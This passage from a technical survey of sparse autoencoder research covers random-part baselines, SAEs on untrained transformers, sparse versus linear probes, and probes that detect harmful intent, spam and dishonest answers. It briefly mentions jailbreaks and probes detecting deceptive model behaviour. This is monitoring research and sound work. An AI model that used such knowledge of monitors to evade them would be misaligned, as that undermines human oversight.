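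A rough calculation shows why good reconstruction doesn't require the true features. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with any given activation. Subtracting the activation's component along that direction removes 0.34², or about 12%, of its squared length. If 20 such steps all worked equally well, 0.88²⁰ ≈ 8% would remain. Later steps work a little less well, but a dictionary unrelated to the true features could still explain most of the variance if the best direction were chosen at each step. An ordinary SAE has a much simpler encoder that chooses all the directions at once, so it would explain less of the variance with such a dictionary.

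In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on data generated from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, used the overlap between features to improve their reconstruction without learning the features themselves. Matryoshka SAEs had poor explained variance but matched the true features best.

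Korznikov and colleagues report low recovery rates, but the missing features are rare. In the long-tailed data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that recovered only the most common features could therefore describe much of an average sample. It would not help a user who is looking for a rare concept, which is where a list of thousands of entries is most attractive.

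The artificial data may also be more crowded than a real model. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.36 on average, ignoring the sign. The average in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to reach 0.15.

Results also depend on how the SAEs are trained. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest decoder direction was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. This contradicts the good result for Matryoshka SAEs in the original benchmark, possibly because Korznikov and colleagues kept the training settings from their own smaller experiment and used a slightly different measure of similarity. TopK's near-perfect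 result with equally common features also shows the effect of training. BatchTopK SAEs have the same kind of encoder and decoder, so they could have represented the correct dictionary too, but training didn't find it. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on each sample. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models, where they found none.

### SAEs with random parts

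For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. They trained both kinds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens:

- In a frozen decoder SAE, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- In a soft-frozen decoder SAE, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random start must stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.
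- In a frozen encoder SAE, the encoder rows stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If the usual scores depend on learned directions and learned firing patterns, the handicapped SAEs should do much worse. These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
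|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder SAE scored 0.87 on auto-interpretation (0.88 elsewhere in the paper), compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Labels for latents in the soft-frozen decoder and frozen encoder SAEs included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". In the frozen encoder SAE, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing would score 0.5.

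Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder SAE, and the other two baseline scores come from the soft-frozen decoder SAE. No single baseline matches the fully trained SAE on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder SAE scores only 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder SAE scores only 0.55 on editing.

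The editing scores understate the differences between the SAEs. RAVEL averages success in changing one attribute with success in preserving others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above that, the frozen encoder SAE 0.14 and the frozen decoder SAE only 0.05. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored just 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines come close to them there mainly because none of the SAEs edits well.

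The probing result is stronger, though it has a similar weakness. The gap of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable when comparing two single scores on this test, and it isn't statistically significant with three seeds either. The test therefore can't show that the two SAEs are equal or that one is better. Karvonen and colleagues also report that single coordinates of the residual stream, without any SAE, reach 0.65 on the same layer, so nearly all of the scores lie in a narrow band above what the raw activations provide. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone helps, because among tens of thousands of latents some will track a given concept by chance.

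Across all layers, models and baselines, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of single-latent probing and 20 of 30 of editing. Each SAE had only three seeds, so the differences that weren't significant could also be real. The baselines are competitive on many tests, but saying they "match" fully trained SAEs overstates the overall results.

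### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder provides two of the three headline scores, so it matters how random it really is. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and t a direction that the latent would ideally learn, both of length 1. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, such as the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02, so r and t are almost at right angles. Training can then move the decoder direction to

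d = 0.8r + 0.6t

The vector 0.8r + 0.6t has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with r is 0.8, as the rule requires, and its similarity with t is 0.6, about 30 times the level expected by chance. If training also picks the best of the 73,728 starting directions for this target, the similarity with t can reach about 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. This rules out a latent that points exactly at the feature, but not one that points partly at it, and partial alignment can be enough to carry a concept. In the first-letter experiment, the latent for "short" supplied the model with the information that the word starts with S, even though its similarity with the direction for an initial S was only 0.12.

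A stricter limit leaves less room to learn:

| Minimum similarity with the start | Possible similarity with a target at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

The scores fall slowly as the limit tightens. Korznikov and colleagues take the small decline in probing and editing as evidence that these measures hardly depend on learned directions. But a similarity of 0.31 is still 15 times the chance level, and may be enough to produce most of the effect. When the decoder is fully frozen, so that its directions cannot move at all, the editing score falls to about 0.55, which favours this second reading for editing. For probing, the fully frozen decoder did better than the soft-frozen one, so learned decoder directions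 do seem to matter little.

The difference arises because probing and auto-interpretation depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder learns freely in both decoder baselines. A latent with a fixed random decoder direction can therefore still have a learned firing pattern. The frozen decoder also depends partly on the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions to resemble the overall spread of real activations. When the random directions were evenly spread instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

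So none of the baselines is a purely random dictionary. The experiments give good evidence that a high score on these measures doesn't prove an SAE has found the network's features, since severely handicapped SAEs also score high. But they don't show that fully trained SAEs have learned nothing. That would require a baseline with no learned parts to score as well on measures sensitive enough to detect a difference. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

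### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

Another control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Some of their random models had the original untrained weights. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, with or without the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of the embeddings, so the same token got a different vector each time.

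They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing. The judge did little better than guessing on the noise control, but its AUROC on the random transformers was close to that for the trained model, especially in the largest model. The gap between trained and random transformers was wider in small models. This agrees with an early result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that auto-interpretation clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

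Random networks can yield readable latents because their input already has structure. If an activation x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, and a layer multiplies it by random weights W, the result is (WD)z. The directions are new, but the same few coefficients in z are active. Each word therefore still produces a recognisable pattern, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to label. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues also suggested that random networks make their input look sparser than it was, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

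What the latents respond to does differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is one token's share of the latent's total activity. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low. A latent for the word "bridge" and a latent for bridges in several languages can get the same interpretability score, but only the second tells a user something that the text itself does not. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

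Karvonen and colleagues replied with a wider set of measures. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of both the trained Pythia-1B and an untrained version. The trained model's SAEs did much better on sparse probing and SCR, where the untrained model's SAEs scored close to or below the raw residual stream. On auto-interpretation, the trained model's SAEs were only slightly better, which largely confirms the original finding. On TPP, the untrained model's SAEs scored higher.

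Not all of the gap in probing between the trained and random models is due to the SAE. A probe with access to the full residual stream was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the trained model's activations held more information for a probe to find. Karvonen and colleagues give the same reason for not comparing TPP across models, and it applies to SCR as well. Their reply shows that some measures depend on whether the model has learned anything, but not that the latents are the model's features, because an SAE that mixed or split those features could also score higher than one trained on a random model.

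Stability across seeds gives a sharper contrast. Gerasimov and colleagues found that almost none of the latents in a GPT-2 with random weights were stable.

### Controls for a new dictionary

Each control rules out a different explanation for a good score, so none of them can replace the others.

| Control | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|
| Single coordinates and principal components of the activations | The measure does not need an SAE |
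| Frozen and soft-frozen decoder | The measure does not need fully learned directions |
| Frozen encoder | The measure does not need learned firing patterns |
| The same model with random weights | The score may come from the text or the architecture |
| Noise in place of the token embeddings | The scoring itself is faulty |
| Artificial data with known features, including a perfect dictionary | The measure does not track recovery |

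Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, using several seeds, and comparing the SAE with the baselines separately on each measure. It also helps to know the practical lowest and highest scores on each measure. On RAVEL, an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, and Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a supervised method, which gives a practical upper end. Where a score's noise level is known, two SAEs that differ by less than that count as tied.

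A test on artificial data should give separate recovery scores for common and rare features, since the average can be high even when the rare ones are lost. Chanin adds a control that shuffles the decoder directions among the latents. Each latent then fires at the right times but writes the wrong direction, so a measure that the shuffle doesn't affect can't support claims about controlling the model.

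Researchers should also compare the dictionary with a second one trained with the same setup but a different random seed. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that SAEBench scores are no substitute for this comparison.

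## Detecting a concept with latents or with a linear probe

Given labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe can learn to detect it directly from the activations, without a dictionary. Latents are worth using for detection only if they work better than the probe, or about as well with some other benefit, such as a detector whose parts a person can read. Comparing the two methods on the same labels and activations shows what the dictionary adds.

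### How a k-sparse probe works

A single latent often covers only part of a concept, so researchers usually combine several in a k-sparse probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built theirs in four steps:

1. Run the language model on labelled texts and record the activation on the last token of each text.
2. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder to get a value for every latent.
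3. For each latent, compare its average value on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Keep the k latents with the largest difference.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the values of these k latents.

Steps 3 and 4 compute

difference for latent i = |average of zᵢ with the concept − average of zᵢ without it|

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

where the weights w and the offset b come from the training labels. An L1 penalty on the weights pushes many of them to zero, so the final probe may use even fewer than k latents.

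Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that the selection in step 3 is biased towards latents with large values. As an invented example, suppose one latent always has the value 2 on texts with the concept and 0 on the others. A second latent fires on nearly all texts, with an average of 33 on those with the concept and 30 on the rest, and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. A probe with k = 1 would choose the second latent because its averages differ by 3 rather than 2. But the first latent separates the texts perfectly, while the second would have an AUROC of only about 0.58 if its values were normally distributed. Tyagi and Heimersheim report that correcting for each latent's average value improves probes with fewer than 32 latents but makes little difference for larger ones.

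### Why researchers expected latents to help

A linear probe for Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights. With 1,024 training examples, these weights can almost always be set to fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A penalty on large weights limits this overfitting, but the data alone don't determine the weights. A k-sparse probe with 16 weights is much less able to fit chance patterns in the training data. If the dictionary has a latent for the concept, training the probe only requires finding that latent.

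The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. Suppose half the texts have the concept, and someone flips a random share q of the labels. The expected difference for each latent is then 1 − 2q times its original value. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks every expected difference to 60% of its original value but doesn't change their order. With enough texts, step 3 would therefore choose the same latents.

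Researchers also hoped that sparse probes would work better on data that differ from the training set. A dense probe can use many weak cues that correlate with the concept in the training data but not elsewhere. A probe restricted to a few latents might have to rely on the concept itself.

These arguments hold only if the right latents exist and the probe can identify them. With very few examples, it is doubtful that the probe can. Suppose 500 latents have nothing to do with the concept, and each fires on any given text with a probability of one half. With four positive and four negative examples, each latent has a 1 in 256 chance of firing on exactly the positive ones, so about two of the 500 would look perfect by chance. With ten examples of each kind, the expected number falls below one in a thousand. A dictionary therefore reduces the number of weights to learn, but the probe has to select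 from many candidate latents.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks to test whether the expected advantage exists. The tasks range from simple ones, such as recognising basketball players by name, to hard ones, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

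They ran most of their experiments on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where their baselines worked best, and took the SAEs from Gemma Scope. As baselines, they applied five methods to the raw activations:

- logistic regression, the standard linear probe
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the training texts with the most similar activations
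- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated someone who has to choose a method without seeing the test data. This person trains every available method, picks the one with the highest AUROC on separate validation data, and uses it on the test data. The researchers ran this procedure once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added to the options. They call the comparison the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow. Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test scores and comparing it with a baseline would have favoured the SAEs, since one of them might win by luck.

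Adding an SAE probe to the methods a user can choose from can make the result worse. Suppose logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.90 on both the validation and the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. A user who picks the method with the higher validation AUROC would choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02 in test AUROC.

In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, selecting from both SAE probes and baselines led to an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test AUROC was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found this unsurprising because an SAE loses some information and a dense probe leaves little room for improvement when data are plentiful.

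Two details of the comparison affect how fair it is to SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues first tried all the available SAEs on this layer and found that probes improved with a higher L0 and a larger k, while width hardly mattered. They then used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths. They based this choice on test scores, which if anything gave the SAE probes a small advantage. But having several SAE probes to choose from makes it more likely that the one selected did well on the validation data by luck. That doesn't explain the result, because the SAE probes also lost in a direct comparison with the baselines.

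Using layer 20 for every task may also favour the baselines slightly. If the model represents a concept with a few clear directions only at another layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related directions at layer 20, but a sparse probe is less able to do this.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement even in harder conditions, which should have suited sparse probes better. This held at every setting as Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from zero to half. They also found no average advantage when they repeated these tests on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE of a different design, TopK, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few individual datasets.

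The selection picked SAE probes quite often, on up to 40 datasets in some conditions. With very few examples, this happened because most methods reached a perfect validation score and the researchers had decided to break ties in favour of SAE probes. The results for the smallest training sets therefore mostly show how well a user would do by choosing an SAE probe by default.

When data are mislabelled, validation scores are unreliable because the validation labels are wrong too. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared ordinary logistic regression directly with one SAE probe that used 128 latents. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but performed poorly as the noise increased. This doesn't contradict the calculation with flipped labels, which describes averages over many texts. In a small sample, the true differences shrink but random variation stays as large as before,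 so unrelated latents can rank above relevant ones. Smith and colleagues summarise these experiments somewhat more favourably, as showing an advantage for sparse probes when labels are highly corrupted or potentially when data are scarce. The averages reported by Kantamneni and colleagues don't show either advantage.

Kantamneni and Engels were more hopeful at first. The title of their early post on the project ended with "Absolutely something!", but they later added that their results had become "substantially more negative". Much of the change came from stronger baselines.

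Their scarcity test reduced both classes together, and their imbalance test went no lower than 5% positives. The training data for a monitor of rare misbehaviour may be more imbalanced, with thousands of ordinary examples and only a handful of bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation using several kinds of probe to detect spam with Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers with Llama 3.3 70B. They compared training on all the available negative examples with training on only as many negatives as positives.

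With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. On text messages instead of emails, even with few positives, AUROC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.031. So negatives can partly make up for a shortage of positives, but the benefit may not carry over to different data.

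Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. With ten or twenty times as many, average performance got worse, probably because the probes learned the style of the generated texts. But the SAE probes, which used 1,024 latents, kept improving. This fits the idea that latents make a probe less sensitive to superficial cues. However, spam is an easy concept for a language model, and a method that gains more from extra data isn't necessarily better overall.

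### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression to texts that differed systematically from the training texts. They tested eight tasks. For three they translated the texts, for three more they altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and for the last two they used existing harder versions. They chose an SAE with an L0 of 114 for this test because descriptions of its latents were available, but their earlier results favoured a higher L0, so a better choice of SAE might have narrowed the gap.

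One possible cause is that the probe relied on latents that coincided with the concept only in the training data. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly and used a language model to describe the eight latents with the largest differences for each task. They then used OpenAI's o1 to rank the descriptions by relevance and removed the least relevant latents. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, the probe needed all eight. The gains were small compared with the loss from the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

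The other possible cause is that even the relevant latents don't generalise. For example, the latent for mentions of a living room does not fire on French text. As a one-latent probe, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French. It was also less active on the phrase in each of 15 other languages than in English. A latent described as responding to laboratory equipment did slightly better on the French texts, at 0.65, although o1 had ranked it last. Kantamneni and colleagues did not investigate why, but suggested that its description could be wrong or that the French test set might contain a misleading cue.

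A linear probe trained only on English may also fail in French, but it can use any direction in the activations, including one that represents living rooms in both languages. A sparse probe can only use what the latents respond to, and a latent that stays at zero on every French example adds nothing to the score.

### Reading every token

In the tests described so far, Kantamneni and colleagues gave their probes only the last token. This works poorly for a concept that appears early in a long text, particularly with latents, which are mostly zero. If a latent fires on "living room" in the second sentence and nowhere else, its value on the last token is zero. Max-pooling solves this by taking a latent's highest value across all the tokens.

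In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported encouraging results with this method in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on either latents or raw activations, from an 18-layer model and from Claude 3 Sonnet, to tell harmful prompts related to bioweapons from harmless ones. A language model wrote the training prompts. On test prompts also written by a language model, max-pooled latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet.

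The latents had their largest advantage on shifted data. When the researchers translated the test prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded them in base64, which writes data as strings of letters and digits, the classifier based on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one based on raw activations. Unlike the living-room latent, which failed, this classifier could combine many latents, and its SAE was trained on data with far more biology than usual. A general-purpose dictionary wouldn't have that extra biology data.

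Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat their findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They also found that classifiers trained on the SAE's error, the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct, classified the prompts about as well as those trained on the latents or the full activations. They suspected that shrinkage left a little of each latent's direction in the error. Where latents alone did worse, adding a classifier's prediction from the error to the latents closed the gap.

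However, the comparison with raw activations uses a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations one coordinate at a time, as they did with the latents. A latent's highest value can show that its concept appears somewhere in the text, but a single coordinate of the residual stream has no special meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling coordinates works poorly.

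They built a better one, an attention probe, which learns both where to look and what to look for. If xₜ is the activation on token t, and q and v are learned directions, then

aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ))

score = a₁(v·x₁) + … + aₙ(v·xₙ)

The weights a add up to 1, so the probe takes an average of v·xₜ that concentrates on the tokens where q·xₜ is high. It needs only two directions and no dictionary. The table shows how often SAE probes with 128 latents beat the baseline:

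| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value across tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either method, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading the whole text. The percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 of 46 datasets, although Kantamneni and colleagues refer to a sample of 60. Either way, SAE probes won only a small minority of comparisons once the baseline could also read every token.

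### Newer designs

A probing gap could shrink as SAEs improve. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka. All eight had about 16,000 latents and were trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. When each probe used 16 latents, newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

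Karvonen and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on the same layer when a probe could use only one latent. The two results are compatible, because keeping general latents intact should help most when the probe is limited to a single latent. A probe with 16 latents can combine several narrow ones instead.

Linear probes detect concepts substantially better than SAE latents, even with a Matryoshka SAE and artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes for the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. In a test with photographs, Zhang and colleagues reported an F1 of about 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original activations, 0.897 for the best combination of TopK latents, and 0.752 for the best combination of ReLU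 latents. They note that the linear classifier had more supervision, so this comparison shows how much information is hard to recover from the latents, not which method uses the same labels better.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more detailed study of one realistic task. They trained probes to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. Other prompts quoted harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The researchers expected latents to do well on shifted data, so they built a shifted test from different collections of prompts, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that had not appeared in training.

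The experiment used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the shifted test. The probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the highest value across tokens (max-pooling) usually worked best, but using only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about harmful content at that token, which would explain why max-pooling helped less here than in the experiment on biology prompts.

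A dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. Single latents were much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Combining at least five latents closed most of the gap, and a probe on about 20 fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. On the shifted data, however, performance fell more for the sparse probes than for the dense one, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

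An unsuitable SAE could have caused this. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user messages, not on conversations with the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on conversations and also continued training the existing ones. Both approaches improved the probes by similar amounts, but continued training closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probing prompts themselves to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

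They also tested whether the problem was the restriction to a few latents or the SAE as a whole. For this, they trained a dense probe on the reconstructed activation, which contains the contributions of all active latents. This table shows how much AUROC it lost compared with a probe on the original activations:

| SAE | Training data | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
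| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

An AUROC of 0.999 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of 1,000 random pairs. A drop of 0.048 raises this rate to about 1 in 20. Part of the gap remains even when the probe can use every latent.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent. The reconstruction still contains enough information to classify familiar prompts, since a probe trained on it loses very little performance on them. But the probe generalizes less well to other prompts, either because the reconstruction lacks the more general signal or because that signal is weaker than other cues that fit the training data equally well.

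The comparison isn't entirely even, because Smith and colleagues had used latents to find and remove some misleading cues from their data, which probably helped the dense probe too. They also warn against extending the result to all shifts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail at compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. A probe that is nearly perfect on one shifted test may therefore fail on another.

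### Why sparse probes fell short

Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations and suspect that several apply:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's features. Even a perfect SAE would then not give a good sparse probe.
- The relevant features may be few, but the SAE may not have learned them cleanly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with others.
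- The dictionary may represent misleading cues just as well as the relevant features. A sparse probe would then have no reason to prefer the right ones.

The first explanation would be the most serious for concept dictionaries. Suppose a concept's strength is the sum of 100 independent features of equal importance. A linear probe can learn one direction for the whole sum, but a sparse probe that uses 20 of the features perfectly would have a correlation of only √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 with the true strength. The SAE would be working as intended, but the concept that the user cares about would not match the variables that the model uses. Smith and colleagues add that harmful intent may be vague and depend on the values of whoever wrote the labels, though they find it surprising in that case that a linear probe generalises so well.

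But this explanation can't account for the results in SynthSAEBench, where every concept is a single feature by construction and the SAEs still did considerably worse than linear probes. That gap must come from what the SAE learned or how its encoder maps activations to latents. Probes also do worse on the SAE's full reconstruction than on the original activations. This fits a flawed or incomplete dictionary better than a concept spread over many clean latents, since a dense probe could combine those latents.

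The faults described for individual latents would have these effects. Absorption makes a general latent miss some cases, and a probe can recover them only if it includes the specific latents that took them over. If those cases don't occur in the training data, nothing in training leads the probe to include those latents. The probe can then score perfectly in training and fail when the data shifts. A latent that fires on only one language causes the same problem. Nobody has measured how much of the performance gap for harmful intent comes from such faults.

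Smith and colleagues also became less sure that the task was a good test of SAEs. They had assumed that a probe with fewer, more meaningful inputs would ignore misleading cues. But if those cues have clean latents, a sparse probe can still use them. A perfect dictionary could be very useful for understanding a model but do no better than a linear probe at detecting a concept for which a user already has labels.

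### Results that favour latents

Other studies have found an advantage for SAE probes. Tillman and Mossing (2025), two researchers at OpenAI, report in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* that SAE probes outperform probes on raw activations when a monitor can spend little computation on each text. In a summary of the work, they specify that SAE probes did better in most of the monitoring tasks they studied.

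They also tested an alternative that needs no dictionary. They gave the model the text along with a description of what to look for, and trained a probe on the resulting activations. This worked better than asking the model directly or probing the activations without the description. It also needed little data and generalised well. But the model has to process an extra prompt for each monitoring task, so the method takes more compute when a monitor has to look for many things.

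Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, used SAE probes to detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. It reports that the probes outperformed other methods when trained on artificial data and applied to real data. They also did better on languages other than English and on wrongly labelled data, conditions in which Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage. This is a company's account of its own work on one task, but the result would be worth replicating independently because many users face the same shift from artificial to real data.

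Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations. They pooled the latents across tokens, turned each into a yes-or-no value, and gave the classifier the whole dictionary. But their raw-activation baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried yes-or-no values in their own pooled test, the results got worse.

As Lamsiyah and colleagues argue, the positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in how they pooled tokens, which latents they used, what classifier they trained and what they compared it with. To find the cause of the difference, a study would have to change these choices one at a time while keeping the model, layer, data split, labels and tuning effort the same. The existing results show that SAE probes can win on particular tasks, but they don't give users a reliable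 way to predict which ones. Trying a linear probe and an attention probe first takes little effort once the labels exist.

A user can also inspect a sparse probe's latents to see what it relies on, a benefit that AUROC doesn't measure. Bricken and colleagues took this further with decision trees, which classify a prompt by testing a few individual latents in turn. The trees did worse than logistic regression but better than trees built on raw activations. They could suit someone who cares more about understanding a classifier than about accuracy, if the latents' labels are right.

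### Google DeepMind's decision

After the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs. They called their probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. Other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering also influenced them, including a test by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

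The team argued more broadly that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple alternatives. It judged that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It planned to turn to other work, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive.

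Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour, and did not claim that everyone should stop working on them. They still considered research on the limitations of SAEs valuable. They recommended less work on improving the balance between reconstruction and sparsity and more on known faults, and considered Matryoshka SAEs an encouraging example of the latter. They could imagine returning to the subject if they found an especially important and tractable question, or if there was significant progress on the core problems.

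## Steering a model and removing knowledge with latents

Using a latent to detect a concept depends only on when the latent fires. Using it to control a model also depends on its decoder direction, which the SAE learned for reconstruction, and on how later layers process that direction. Researchers have tested whether latents can be used to make a model express a concept, and whether they can be used to remove a concept or a piece of knowledge.

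### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

To steer with a latent, researchers either add its decoder direction d to the activation x with some strength α, or clamp the latent, which means fixing its value at α:

adding: x + αd

clamping: x + (α − z)d

Here z is the latent's value on the token. Adding and clamping have the same effect when z is 0. If z is 30 and α is 100, adding raises the latent's total contribution to 130, while clamping sets it to 100. Clamping to 0 removes the contribution, and a negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

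A steering vector that is too short has no visible effect, and one that is too long ruins the text. Long vectors do this partly because the layers of a model such as Gemma 2 rescale each activation to a roughly standard length before using it. Suppose an activation has length 100 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. After rescaling, adding a vector of length 50 leaves the original content at 100/√(100² + 50²) ≈ 89% of its size without steering. A vector of length 300 leaves only 32%, and the model loses much of what it had computed about the prompt.

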